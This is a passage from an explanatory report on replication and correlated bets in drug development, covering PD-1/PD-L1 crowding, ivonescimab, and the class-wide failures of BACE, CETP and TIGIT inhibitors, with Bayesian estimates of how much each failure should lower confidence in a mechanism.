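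The project could not finish most of its experiments, partly because the original papers left out essential details and some authors did not help. The missing experiments might have replicated better or worse than the completed ones. The project also usually repeated each experiment only once, so some failures will have been due to bad luck or the replicators' mistakes.

These rates measure different things and come mostly from cancer research, so they can't be used to calculate the probability that a particular finding in another field is false. But they suggest that an exciting result from one laboratory should be given roughly even odds of being true, at best, until someone else repeats it.

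### Listing what a portfolio depends on

A funder can ask each project which published findings would make it stop if they turned out to be false, and who has independently reproduced them. It can then list the findings that several projects name, estimate how much money would be lost if each were false, and multiply that by the chance that it is. A funder can ask the same questions about a method that several AI alignment groups share.

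Suppose a funder has 20 projects worth $5 million each, and many of them rely on more than one finding.

| Finding | Projects that cite it | Share of their value lost if false | Chance it is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many laboratories have confirmed it | 12 | 90% | 5% | $2.7 million |
| One laboratory reported it, and the projects need it | 6 | 80% | 50% | $12 million |
| Famous but doubtful, and the projects barely need it | 15 | 2% | 70% | $1.1 million |

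The numbers are invented, but the rows resemble the genetic evidence for amyloid, the c-kit cells and Aβ∗56. Ranking the findings by citations would send the replication money to the most-cited one, where it would do the least good. The finding in the middle row has the fewest citations but the largest expected loss. If it is false and half the money is still unspent, stopping the six projects that rely on it would save about $12 million, so a $500,000 replication would be well worth funding.

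The replication should go to a laboratory with no stake in the result. The original authors should help with the method, and everyone should agree beforehand on what would count as a failure. Even then, one attempt may not settle whether the finding is true. Suppose a replication succeeds 80% of the time when a finding is true and 5% of the time when it is false. Starting from even odds, a success cuts the chance that the finding is false to about 6%, while a failure raises it to 83%. A second independent failure would raise it to 96%. The funder might therefore pause new spending after the first failure and cancel the projects only after the second.

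## PD-1 and PD-L1: many companies on a target that works

The claim that blocking PD-1 helps patients has some of the strongest independent support in cancer medicine. Rival companies have shown it with different antibodies in many kinds of cancer, so there is little risk that the whole class will fail together, as the IGF-1R drugs did. Critics of the crowding on PD-1 say instead that it is wasteful, with too many similar drugs and too many trials competing for the same patients.

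### How PD-1 restrains immune cells

T cells are immune cells that can kill infected or cancerous cells. They have a protein called PD-1 on their surface, and they become less active when PD-L1, a protein on other cells, attaches to it. This helps protect healthy tissue, but many tumours produce PD-L1 too. *Overcoming resistance to anti-PD-1/PD-L1 therapy in cancer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2002 finding that the main trigger for PD-L1 production is interferon gamma, a substance that T cells release when they attack, so an immune attack can cause a tumour to produce the protein that suppresses it.

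An antibody that sticks to either protein keeps the two apart and releases the brake. Doctors call these drugs checkpoint inhibitors. Because they act on the immune system rather than on a mutation found in one kind of tumour, the same drug can treat many cancers. But releasing the brake doesn't help if T cells never recognized the tumour as abnormal, and it can also make them attack healthy organs.

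Li and colleagues collected 118 trials, with 22,433 patients, in which PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs were given alone. When the drugs were the first treatment, the share of patients whose tumours shrank substantially ranged from 14.8% to 53%, and was only about 15% in stomach and liver cancer. Many patients benefit little from these drugs, so companies have had good reason to keep testing them in other cancers, in better-chosen patients and alongside other treatments.

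### Counting the crowd

The FDA approved the first PD-1 drug in 2014. Two years later, The Cancer Letter's *With 20 Agents, 803 Trials, and 166,736 Patient Slots* listed every trial of such drugs in the US registry. The table starts with the count from that list, continues with a series of registry surveys, and ends with a count by Li and colleagues.

| Date | Trials | Planned patients | Approved drugs |
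|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 803 | 166,736 | 3 in the US |
| September 2017 | 1,506 active | not given | 5 worldwide |
| September 2019 | 2,975 active | over 500,000 | 9 worldwide |
| September 2020 | 3,674 active | not given | 10 worldwide |
| April 2025 | 7,381, including finished trials | not given | 32 worldwide |

The last row includes finished trials, which makes it look as if the number had doubled since 2020. The 2020 total including finished trials was 4,400, about 1,000 more than a year earlier. The total has since grown by roughly 650 trials a year, so growth seems to have slowed, although Li and colleagues searched the registry differently. The Cancer Research Institute, a US nonprofit that tracks these trials, found that the number of new trials fell slightly in 2022, for the first time.

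Approvals have sped up, and 21 of the 32 approved drugs have arrived since 2021. China's regulator was the first to approve 19 of them, and the FDA was the first to approve 10.

The 803 trials in 2016 were spread unevenly across the 20 agents. Merck's pembrolizumab and Bristol-Myers Squibb's nivolumab accounted for 69% of them, AstraZeneca and Genentech for another 24%, and all other companies for 6.5%. Most of the trials therefore tested a few drugs in new cancers and new combinations. Latecomers mattered more afterwards, and by 2020 trials of antibodies that the FDA had not approved were growing fastest.

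The field looks much more crowded when drugs still in the laboratory are included. L.E.K. Consulting, which sells strategy advice to drug companies, used a commercial database to count 194 drugs in development against PD-1 and 191 against PD-L1 at the end of 2024. Some drugs may appear in both counts. The venture investor who writes the LifeSciVC blog puts the total at more than 300.

LifeSciVC also cites a figure from PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade group. In 1990–2003 a drug class took about 15 years to get three FDA approvals, and in 2013–2021 it took about two. PhRMA has an interest in showing that new drugs soon face competition. If the figure is right, though, most of these rivals must have been racing one another on the strength of early results, before the first drug was approved, because trials of a cancer drug take about ten years.

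### What the crowding cost

Patients who volunteer for trials are scarce. In 2016 Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre, put the share of American patients who join a trial at about 5%. With roughly 1.7 million new US cancer cases a year, that is about 85,000 people. The 803 trials had places for two years' worth of these volunteers, though they also recruited abroad and over several years, so they could not have used up all the available patients. But Mark Ratain of the University of Chicago told The Cancer Letter that many of the trials were competing for the same patients, even while more people were looking for an immunotherapy trial than could find one. Companies could struggle to fill another lung cancer trial while people with rarer cancers had no trial to join.

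Recruitment was slow in the United States. In a sample of 55 trials from 2019, a typical US hospital or clinic enrolled one patient every four or five months, while a typical Chinese one enrolled 1.5 a month in trials of a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug given alone. Competition between trials was one reason. Another was that many Americans could get an approved PD-1 drug from their own doctor, so they had less reason to volunteer than Chinese patients, most of whom could not.

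Elizabeth Jaffee of Johns Hopkins said patients with the same cancer responded similarly to all of the drugs. Yet only nine of the 803 trials compared two of them directly. Peter Bach of Memorial Sloan Kettering said companies had little reason to pay for a trial they might lose, because they could charge a monopoly price without showing that their drug was better. As a result, doctors had more drugs to choose from but very little evidence for choosing between them. *A multicenter, real‐world study on effectiveness and safety* counts more than 657 trials in China by over 150 companies, and says the drugs are so similar that they have become known as "PD-X".

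By September 2019, 76% of active trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs combined them with another treatment. These combinations involved 295 other targets, 136 more than two years earlier. Trial registries don't record why companies chose each combination, so these counts can't show whether the choices were indiscriminate. Some of the reasons were commercial. Brian Druker of Oregon Health & Science University said many companies expected to save money by owning a PD-1 drug instead of buying a rival's to use in combinations. A company that owns one has an incentive to pair it with its other drugs.

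Better reasoning might not have prevented many of the failures. *Late-phase strategies to overcome limitations of PD-1/PD-L1 therapy* (Andresyuk, Porozova and colleagues, 2026) reports that many combinations with a sound biological rationale lose their benefit in late trials. M7824, for example, blocked both PD-L1 and TGF-beta, a protein that suppresses immune cells. It entered trials in 2015, but its developers ended several later studies after it missed their main goals, and regulators have approved no drug of this type. Companies had no more success combining TIGIT drugs with PD-1 drugs.

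Trials also became smaller, with the average number of planned patients falling from 429 in 2014 to 129 in 2019. Some of this was sensible, because companies had moved on to rarer cancers and to patients selected by a biomarker. But small trials often can't show whether a treatment works. If adding a second drug raises the response rate from 30% to 45%, a trial with 55 patients in each group has only a 38% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would take about 160 in each group. And if 100 such trials tested added drugs that did nothing, two or three would still show a statistically significant benefit by chance. Three companies with near-identical antibodies could each run an inconclusive trial when one joint trial would have been large enough to give a clear answer.

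Pazdur also asked whether the money and the patients would be better spent on new targets. L.E.K. reports that the number of new targets entering development fell from about 100 in 2015 to 30 in 2024, while the total number of drugs nearly doubled. Over half of the 4,500 or so human proteins that a drug could plausibly act on have never had a drug programme. These figures are consistent with familiar targets crowding out new ones, but the timing doesn't fit PD-1 as the cause. The number of new targets held steady at 80 to 110 a year until 2020, when PD-1 trials were multiplying fastest, and dropped only afterwards. Some of the drop may not be real, because L.E.K.'s count leaves out drugs with no specified target, and companies have good reason to keep new targets secret.

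### What patients gained

As of September 2016, the FDA had approved PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs for six kinds of cancer. By 2025, approvals worldwide covered 26. That is a large benefit, but pembrolizumab alone is approved for 20 of the 26, so testing one drug widely could in principle have produced most of the benefit.

Progress probably would have been slower with only one company. In August 2016, Bristol's nivolumab failed in a trial as a first treatment for advanced lung cancer. The Cancer Letter noted that the result might have been different if Bristol had selected patients by a biomarker or added chemotherapy. Merck's pembrolizumab, another PD-1 drug, has since become a standard first treatment for lung cancer. If Bristol had owned the only PD-1 drug, the failed trial could have delayed a useful treatment for these patients by years. This is a good argument for having several companies with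 different trial plans, but a much weaker one for having dozens.

Jaffee argued more broadly that limiting the number of programmes would have slowed the search for cancers and combinations in which the drugs work. Druker added that the trials would give more than 160,000 people free access to promising drugs. This would benefit people who would otherwise go without, though trials of a new target could also offer free drugs.

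More suppliers should also lower prices, which Ratain considered the main test of whether the competition was worthwhile. Early evidence from the United States was discouraging, as the three approved drugs all cost around $150,000 a year in 2016. China is a better place to look for an effect because so many of the newer drugs are sold there, and its prices are far below American ones. But the Chinese state insurer bargains for most of the population and could probably have won large discounts from four or five suppliers, so the low prices don't show that patients needed the rest.

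### What regulators could do about it

No US agency can tell companies which drugs to develop, or assign patients to the most useful trials. In 2016 Pazdur could only urge companies to collaborate, especially on biomarkers that predict who will respond. Jedd Wolchok of Memorial Sloan Kettering wanted them to hold a summit to discuss why they needed so many similar products. Robert Cook-Deegan, a health policy researcher, thought everyone would gain from ranking the trials by importance, but doubted anyone could get enough agreement to do it.

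In a 2022 article, Pazdur and Julia Beaver, also of the FDA, called checkpoint inhibitor development the "Wild West" and argued that combining "redundant efforts" would save money and protect patients, according to AJMC's *trials for cancer immunotherapies grows significantly from 2017 to 2021*. The FDA also warned companies against relying on single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the new drug, for patients whose cancer had resisted earlier treatment. Such trials are quick and cheap, but they can't show whether a new antibody is better than those already on sale.

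The FDA can influence companies more by setting standards of evidence than by appealing for cooperation. Requiring a comparison group makes a near-copy more expensive to develop without forbidding it, and gives doctors better information if the drug succeeds. It also raises costs for companies whose drugs really are different.

### Blocking PD-1 and VEGF together

Most recently, companies have crowded into antibodies that block both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein tumours use to grow new blood vessels. By early 2020 the FDA had already approved four pairings of a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug with a separate drug against VEGF or its receptors. Ivonescimab, from the Chinese company Akeso, blocks both proteins with one molecule. Summit Therapeutics, a small American company, bought the rights for the United States, Europe and some other markets in 2022, in a deal worth up to $5 billion.

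Ivonescimab was the first drug in this crowd to beat pembrolizumab in a direct comparison. The HARMONi-2 trial enrolled 398 people in China with untreated advanced lung cancer whose tumours had PD-L1. Their cancer stayed in check for a median of 11.1 months on ivonescimab and 5.8 on pembrolizumab. The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026) reports that patients on ivonescimab also lived longer, for a median of 30.8 months against 22.6. In HARMONi-6, where both groups also received chemotherapy, patients lived for a median of 27.9 months on ivonescimab and 23.7 on tislelizumab, another PD-1 antibody, according to CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026).

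These results are strong evidence for blocking VEGF as well as PD-1, but weaker evidence for the new molecule itself, because neither trial compared it with a PD-1 antibody plus a separate VEGF drug.

Soon after the early results, OncologyPipeline's *Looking for an ivonescimab encore* reported that BioNTech and Instil Bio had already licensed similar antibodies, and that five more in clinical trials at Chinese companies had no partner yet. BioPharma Dive later described two others, one from Crescent Biopharma and one from Ottimo that blocks a VEGF receptor instead of VEGF itself. Counting ivonescimab, that makes at least ten, and probably more. Among large companies, Merck licensed one of these drugs, and Pfizer announced three phase 3 trials at once, as Obradovic, a drug development consultant, notes in *Anti-PD-1 x VEGF Bispecifics Race in the Late-Stage Clinical Development Gets Intense*.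 In September 2026 AstraZeneca paid $2 billion for a tenth of Summit.

Crescent's chief executive said its drug was "purpose-built" to mimic the effects of ivonescimab, a drug with good trial results. PD-1 is a proven target, but the drugs that followed ivonescimab are correlated bets, because they all depend on the further claim that blocking VEGF at the same time helps patients live longer.

That claim is still uncertain outside China. The HARMONi trial tested ivonescimab in people with EGFR-mutated lung cancer that had worsened despite a targeted drug. Adding ivonescimab to chemotherapy delayed progression or death by more than two months (Gardner, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, 2026). But the survival benefit was not statistically significant at the planned final analysis, and the FDA rejected the application in November 2026. MarketWatch's *The FDA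 declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026) reports that the agency would not accept a positive trend or a later analysis.

The oncologist Natasha Leighl disagrees. In *Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab* (2026), she argues that the later analysis is stronger because it followed patients for longer, and that the survival difference is real. She may be right about the drug, but the FDA still had a good reason to refuse. A company that can keep analysing its data until the result looks significant will sometimes get a significant result for a drug that doesn't work.

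Two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced better news from HARMONi-3, a trial that recruited in Asia and the West and gave everyone chemotherapy. Among 603 people with squamous lung cancer, a type that starts in the cells lining the airways, ivonescimab cut the risk of progression or death by 30% compared with pembrolizumab and delayed it by a median of 4.0 months. OncLive's *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Meets PFS End Point in First-Line Squamous NSCLC* (2026) reports that serious side effects from treatment were more common with ivonescimab (30.6%) than with pembrolizumab (23.1%). The trial found only a "favorable trend" in survival.

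Delayed progression is a surrogate for longer survival, but a drug's effect on survival can be much smaller. In HARMONi-2, ivonescimab cut the risk of progression or death by 49% and the risk of death by 27%. If the benefit shrank to the same degree in HARMONi-3, the drug would cut the risk of death by about 15%. Summit would then need more than 1,000 deaths for an 80% chance of a significant result, which is more than the number of patients in the squamous group. About 180 deaths would be enough if the drug cut the risk of death by closer to 34%, as it did in HARMONi-6, which is the closer match because it also tested ivonescimab with chemotherapy in squamous lung cancer.

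HARMONi-3 has a separate group of about 1,000 patients with non-squamous lung cancer. Their results are due in the first half of 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA won't approve Summit, Akeso's ivonescimab* (2026).

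## BACE, CETP and TIGIT inhibitors: setbacks across whole drug classes

Rival companies started large trials of BACE, CETP and TIGIT inhibitors before anyone had shown that acting on these targets helps patients, and most of the drugs failed. PD-1 drugs, by contrast, already worked when other companies copied them. BACE inhibitors are pills that stop the brain from making amyloid-beta. CETP inhibitors raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which companies hoped would prevent heart attacks. TIGIT inhibitors release a brake on immune cells, as PD-1 drugs do. In all three classes, some companies carried on for years after the first large trial failed. Whether that was sensible depends on how much that failure should have lowered their confidence.

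### A failed drug or a failed mechanism

Some drugs fail because of a flaw in the molecule, such as damaging the liver or not reaching the brain in sufficient amounts. A rival with a different molecule can reasonably carry on. But if a drug acts on its target as intended and patients still don't benefit, the mechanism has failed, and other drugs in the class are likely to fail too.

The model from the start of this reference shows how much a failure should matter. Again, q is the chance that the mechanism is right, and r is the chance that a drug works if it is. After n drugs have failed, Bayes' rule gives

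P(mechanism is right) = q(1 − r)^n / (q(1 − r)^n + 1 − q).

If q and r are both 30%, confidence in the mechanism falls to about 23% after one failure, 13% after three and 7% after five. The first failure makes little difference because 70% of drugs would fail even if the mechanism were right. The chance that the next drug works falls from 9% at the start to 7%, 4% and 2%.

A failure should be stronger evidence against a mechanism when researchers have proof of target engagement, meaning measurements showing that the drug acted on its target in patients. If the mechanism is right, such a drug should have a better chance of working, perhaps 70% instead of 30%, because it has already avoided many of the ways a molecule can fail. A drug that barely touches its target might have a 5% chance even if the mechanism is right. The table starts from 30% confidence in the mechanism in each case.

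| Failures so far | Typical drugs (r = 30%) | Drugs proven to hit the target (r = 70%) | Drugs that barely touch it (r = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 11% | 29% |
| 3 | 13% | 1% | 27% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.1% | 25% |

When a drug is proven to hit its target and still fails, that one failure lowers confidence in the target more than three ordinary failures do. Five failures of drugs that barely touch the target hardly lower it at all, which is why the early anti-amyloid antibodies provided so little evidence about amyloid.

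The table assumes that each drug gets an independent test, but real trials often share a flaw. Suppose that, even if the mechanism is right, there is a 50% chance that all the trials treat patients too late for any drug to help, and that otherwise each drug has a 60% chance of working. Each drug still has a 30% chance of working if the mechanism is right, and the first failure still cuts confidence in the mechanism to 23%. But after five failures confidence is 18% instead of 7%, because trials that may share a flaw provide less evidence than independent ones.

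### BACE inhibitors: less amyloid-beta, worse memory

The enzyme BACE1 makes the first of the two cuts that release amyloid-beta, and gamma-secretase makes the second. Lilly had already tried blocking gamma-secretase with semagacestat. The company stopped those trials in August 2010 because patients on the drug were losing memory and everyday skills faster than those on placebo, and more of them were getting skin cancer. Blocking gamma-secretase also interferes with the many other proteins it cuts, including Notch, which helps control how cells grow.

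BACE1 looked safer. *Amyloid‐β in Alzheimer's disease* describes a 2001 study of mice bred without the enzyme, which survived and seemed normal. Another group found that suppressing BACE1 reversed memory problems in mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition. But some later studies of mice without BACE1 reported seizures, poor memory and behaviour resembling schizophrenia. After semagacestat, these findings were good reasons to suspect that BACE1 also has useful functions in the brain.

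Companies also had trouble finding a tolerable molecule. Lilly's LY2811376 lowered amyloid-beta in people's spinal fluid, but *Review on anti-alzheimer drug development* reports that it proved toxic in longer preclinical studies, and Lilly dropped it. One drug's failure gave rivals no reason to give up, and five other BACE inhibitors reached large trials. Most of the figures below come from *History and progress of hypotheses and clinical trials for Alzheimer’s disease*, which appeared while Eisai's elenbecestat was still in phase 3.

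| Drug | Companies | Largest fall in amyloid-beta | Last large trial stopped | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verubecestat | Merck | 90% | February 2018 | No benefit, early worsening of cognition |
| Atabecestat | Janssen | 95% | May 2018 | Signs of liver damage |
| Lanabecestat | AstraZeneca and Lilly | 75% | June 2018 | No sign of benefit |
| Umibecestat | Novartis and Amgen | not given | July 2019 | Worsening of cognition |
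| Elenbecestat | Eisai and Biogen | 80% | September 2019 | Risks outweighed benefits |

These drugs clearly engaged their target. If a BACE inhibitor cuts amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid by 90% and still fails, low potency can't explain the failure.

The harm to cognition was small but appeared quickly. Merck's first large trial, EPOCH, enrolled people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's. After 13 weeks, those on the higher dose scored 0.8 points worse than the placebo group on a 70-point test of memory and thinking, according to *Further analyses of the safety of verubecestat*. The gap had closed by week 78. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, also shrank by about 5.7% on the drug, compared with 5.0% on placebo. Other anti-amyloid drugs have had similar effects, and nobody knows what they mean for patients. Merck's second trial, APECS, found early worsening in both cognition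 and daily functioning among people with milder symptoms.

A 0.8-point difference found after the fact could be chance on its own, but Novartis and Amgen stopped umibecestat because of the same problem, and *Long-term safety and tolerability of atabecestat (JNJ-54861911), an oral BACE1 inhibitor* reports a trend in the same direction at two doses. Blocking BACE1 itself is the most likely cause, because different molecules from different companies seldom share an accidental side effect. The problem also appeared within 13 weeks, which suggests that the drugs caused it, since Alzheimer's itself usually changes little in that time.

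In the same study, 12 of the 104 people who took atabecestat had a liver enzyme rise to more than three times the normal limit. This was a good reason for Janssen to stop, but not for companies testing other BACE inhibitors. They should have worried more about the cognitive trend, even though it wasn't statistically significant.

Merck stopped its EPOCH trial for lack of benefit in February 2017, and the last of its rivals stopped 31 months later. The rivals had a good argument for continuing at first, because EPOCH treated people who already had dementia and most of the other trials treated people at an earlier stage. APECS, which treated people with early symptoms, weakened that argument a year later. Janssen and Novartis could still say that they were testing people with no symptoms. Eisai had a weaker case because its patients had symptoms much like those in APECS, yet its trials ran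 for another 19 months.

The failures are strong evidence against blocking most of BACE1's activity, but much weaker evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. Stopping amyloid-beta production doesn't quickly remove existing plaque, and harm from losing BACE1 activity could have hidden a benefit of lower amyloid-beta. The protective Icelandic mutation cuts production by about 40% from birth, while these drugs cut it by 75 to 95% in old age. None of the trials showed what a lower dose would do if taken for decades.

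### CETP inhibitors: the wrong cholesterol

People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, and in the 1990s many researchers thought HDL was the reason. CETP is a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL, the "bad" cholesterol that builds up in arteries. *Novel and Emerging LDL-C Lowering Strategies* notes that people born with faulty copies of the CETP gene have much more HDL and somewhat less LDL. A drug that blocked CETP therefore seemed likely to improve both.

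| Drug | Company | HDL | LDL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Pfizer | up 72% | down 25% | More deaths; stopped in 2006 |
| Dalcetrapib | Roche | up about 30% | little change | No benefit; stopped in 2012 |
| Evacetrapib | Lilly | up 135% | down 37% | No benefit; stopped in 2015 |
| Anacetrapib | Merck | up 104% | modest fall | Small benefit; dropped in 2017 |
| Obicetrapib | NewAmsterdam | up | down 33% | Main trial still running |

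Pfizer's torcetrapib changed cholesterol as intended, but more patients died taking it than not. In its main trial of 15,067 patients, 49 people on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 35 in the comparison group, and 40 died of other causes, compared with 20, according to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*.

When Pfizer stopped the trial, nobody knew whether the molecule or the mechanism was to blame. Researchers later found that torcetrapib raises blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone through effects unrelated to CETP. *Obicetrapib*, a review by researchers with ties to that drug's maker, says none of the later CETP inhibitors share these effects. *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein* explains that the developers of those later drugs have had to check for the effects with dedicated blood pressure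 studies. The rivals were therefore right to blame torcetrapib's toxicity on the molecule. But the trial should still have troubled them, because torcetrapib had raised HDL by more than 70% with no visible benefit to offset the harm.

Dalcetrapib was a cleaner test of the HDL idea because it raised HDL but barely changed LDL. It did not help patients. Also in 2012, geneticists reported that people with a gene variant that raises HDL alone have no fewer heart attacks than anyone else. HDL now looked like a marker of good health rather than a cause of it. The companies that carried on could still hope their drugs would help by lowering LDL.

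Patients who took evacetrapib had no fewer heart attacks or strokes, even though it lowered LDL about as much as a moderate dose of a statin and so should have worked. *Newer and Emerging LDL-C Lowering Agents and Implications for ASCVD Residual Risk* suggests that the trial was too short, since it followed patients for only slightly over two years.

Anacetrapib's results make that explanation more plausible. Merck continued its trial of more than 30,000 patients after Roche and Lilly had given up. After about four years, 10.8% of people on anacetrapib had suffered a major coronary event, such as a heart attack, compared with 11.8% on placebo. Longer follow-up, to 6.4 years, confirmed the benefit. *Lipid management in type 2 diabetes and non-HDL-cholesterol* attributes the benefit to lower levels of LDL and similar particles, not to higher HDL. Merck decided not to seek approval because the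 benefit was modest and the drug builds up in body fat.

If Merck had stopped in 2012, doctors might have concluded that blocking CETP does nothing. The idea that raising HDL prevents heart attacks had failed. The idea that lowering LDL prevents them was a separate hypothesis with far better evidence, from statins, and a company could still believe it after every one of these failures.

The case for obicetrapib rests on lowering LDL alone. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports a trial of about 2,500 people already taking other cholesterol drugs, in which obicetrapib lowered LDL by 32.6% more than placebo after 84 days. The difference had shrunk to 24.0% after a year, according to NewAmsterdam Pharma (2025). In July 2026 a committee of the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, recommended approving the drug (*Summary of opinion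 (initial authorisation)*, 2026).

LDL is still only a surrogate for cardiovascular events, though a well-established one. In statin trials, each fall of 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) cut major cardiovascular events by about 22%. If obicetrapib works the same way, a fall of 24 to 33% from a starting level of 100 mg/dL would cut them by 14 to 19%. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive called an early hint of such a benefit "strong and unexpected", because a difference usually takes at least a year to appear. But NewAmsterdam itself says the effect on cardiovascular events remains to be determined. Its PREVAIL trial should settle the question. Veeva, a software company that republishes trial records, lists the trial with 9,541 participants. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) said in May that it expected the result of an interim analysis in early 2027.

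### TIGIT inhibitors: from 12 patients to 25 pivotal trials

After drugs that block PD-1 succeeded, every large cancer drug company wanted to find another protein that restrains the immune system. TIGIT, a protein on T cells and other immune cells, makes them less active when it attaches to CD155, which many tumours make in large amounts. TIGIT also competes for CD155 with CD226, a protein that activates the same cells. Blocking TIGIT should therefore remove the inhibition and leave more CD155 for CD226 to bind.

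The animal evidence was good. Smail, Hamza and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Right Key, the Wrong Lock* that mice without TIGIT controlled several kinds of tumour better and did not develop obvious autoimmune disease. Antibodies against TIGIT had only a small effect on their own in many mouse experiments, but they often worked well with a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug.

The results of CITYSCAPE, a phase 2 trial that Roche presented in 2020, drew companies to TIGIT. The 135 participants had advanced lung cancer and received the PD-L1 drug atezolizumab, plus either the TIGIT antibody tiragolumab or a placebo. Tumours shrank substantially in 31.3% of people on the combination and 16.2% of those given the placebo. *Targeting TIGIT for cancer immunotherapy* gives a hazard ratio of 0.57, meaning the combination cut the rate of progression or death by 43%.

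Nearly all of the benefit was in patients whose tumours had a lot of PD-L1. *Emergence of the CD226 Axis in Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that 66% of them (19 of 29) responded to the combination and 24% (7 of 29) to atezolizumab alone. Among people with less PD-L1, the combination did no better than atezolizumab. A
 gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned comparison, but its margin of error runs from about 18 to 65 percentage points, so the true benefit could have been less than half of what Roche saw. Shrinking a tumour is also only a surrogate for living longer. The review said at the time that phase 3 trials would be critical because the numbers were so small.

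Most companies didn't wait for them. The FDA gave tiragolumab breakthrough status, which speeds up development, in January 2021. By that year 15 companies had TIGIT antibodies in clinical development, according to *Targeting TIGIT for Immunotherapy of Cancer*. Owl Posting's *the ballad of tigit*, an essay on the class, reports that GSK paid $625 million upfront for iTeos's antibody and Novartis paid $300 million for an option on BeiGene's. Roche and Merck each ran about a dozen trials at once, in different cancers and patient groups. According to the essay, a company that tests only one cancer risks losing all the others to its competitors.

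| Date | Drug and companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Tiragolumab, Roche | No delay in small-cell lung cancer; missed its goal in PD-L1-high lung cancer |
| July 2024 | Tiragolumab, Roche | Patients did worse than the control group in another lung cancer trial |
| November 2024 | Tiragolumab, Roche | No significant survival benefit in PD-L1-high lung cancer |
| By 2025 | Vibostolimab, Merck | Whole programme ended after several failed trials |
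| April 2025 | Ociperlimab, BeiGene | Phase 3 trial stopped for futility |
| 2025 | Belrestotug, GSK and iTeos | Programme ended; iTeos closed down |
| December 2025 | Domvanalimab, Arcus and Gilead | Stomach and oesophageal cancer trial stopped for futility |
| April 2026 | Domvanalimab, Arcus and Gilead | Lung cancer trial stopped for futility |

The small-cell result was easy to dismiss, since few new drugs work in that disease. *New Therapeutic Targets TIGIT, LAG-3 and TIM-3* reports that patients went a median of 5.4 months before their cancer progressed with tiragolumab and 5.6 months without it. The other trial that missed its goal in spring 2022, SKYSCRAPER-01, was much more important because it tested the drug in the kind of patients who had done so well in CITYSCAPE.

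But SKYSCRAPER-01 was a near miss. According to *TIGIT in cancer*, tiragolumab delayed progression from 5.6 to 7.0 months, just short of the trial's strict standard. Roche waited for the survival data, and in 2023 an accidental leak of early figures raised hopes again. In the final analysis, patients on the combination lived for a median of 23.1 months, compared with 16.9 for the others. Medians can be erratic, though, and the comparison over the whole trial gave a hazard ratio of 0.87, with a margin of error from 0.71 to 1.08, so the drug might have cut the death rate by as much as 29% or raised it by as much as 8%. This result rules out the dramatic benefit that companies had paid for, though it doesn't prove that blocking TIGIT is useless.

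The final analysis came two and a half years after the first miss, and rivals kept recruiting in the meantime. When another of Roche's trials went badly in July 2024, OncologyPipeline's *Where next for TIGIT?* counted 25 pivotal TIGIT trials (those large enough to support approval). The ones that had not yet failed were seeking more than 15,000 patients. One exception was Novartis, which handed back its rights to ociperlimab in July 2023 and gave up the $300 million.

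Companies that kept developing TIGIT drugs could argue that Roche had built the wrong antibody. An antibody is shaped like a Y, and its tail can recruit other immune cells to kill whatever the arms bind. The drugs from Roche, Merck and BeiGene had working tails. TIGIT is found on cells that suppress the immune response, which a cancer drug should kill, but also on the T cells that attack tumours. To avoid killing those T cells, Arcus and its partner Gilead developed domvanalimab with an inactive tail. In mice, however, one TIGIT antibody had lost its effect on tumours when researchers disabled its tail.

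Domvanalimab also had encouraging phase 2 results. In December 2022, months after Roche's first failures, Gilead announced in *Anti-TIGIT Domvanalimab-Containing Study Arms Improve Progression-Free Survival Compared to Anti-PD1 Alone* that adding it to a PD-1 drug had cut the risk of progression or death by 35 to 45%. In another phase 2 trial, people with stomach or oesophageal cancer who received domvanalimab, a PD-1 drug and chemotherapy survived for a median of 26.7 months, but the trial did not compare them with patients on standard treatment. The combination gave no survival advantage in a phase 3 trial that made this comparison, according to Fierce Biotech's *Arcus discontinues Gilead-partnered TIGIT trials due to futility*.

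The failure of both designs makes it harder to blame the molecules. Roche had also chosen tiragolumab's dose to occupy as many TIGIT receptors as possible, so poor target engagement is unlikely to explain its failure. Suppose that after CITYSCAPE a company was 60% confident in the mechanism, and thought that if the mechanism was right, a drug that engaged the target would work half the time. After tiragolumab failed, its confidence would have fallen to 43%, still high enough to justify finishing trials already under way. After vibostolimab, ociperlimab and belrestotug had failed too, it would have been 9%, and after domvanalimab failed, under 5%.

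One phase 3 trial, SKYSCRAPER-08, did succeed. People with a type of oesophageal cancer lived significantly longer on tiragolumab, atezolizumab and chemotherapy than on chemotherapy alone. But atezolizumab is a PD-L1 drug, and PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs can help these patients without a TIGIT drug, so the trial can't show that tiragolumab added anything. Smail and colleagues take the result as a sign that blocking TIGIT may work in selected cancers.

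AstraZeneca is now the main company still developing TIGIT inhibitors. Its drug rilvegostomig blocks both TIGIT and PD-1, and OncologyPipeline's *Astra extends its big pivotal TIGIT plan* reports on plans for an eleventh phase 3 trial. AstraZeneca's *A Phase III, Randomized, Double-blind, Multicenter, Global Study of Rilvegostomig or Pembrolizumab* describes one of these trials, which compares the two drugs, each with chemotherapy, in 1,160 people with lung cancer. If rilvegostomig does better, patients will have a better drug, but blocking TIGIT may not be the reason, because rilvegostomig might block PD-1 more effectively than pembrolizumab does.

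### What TIGIT cost

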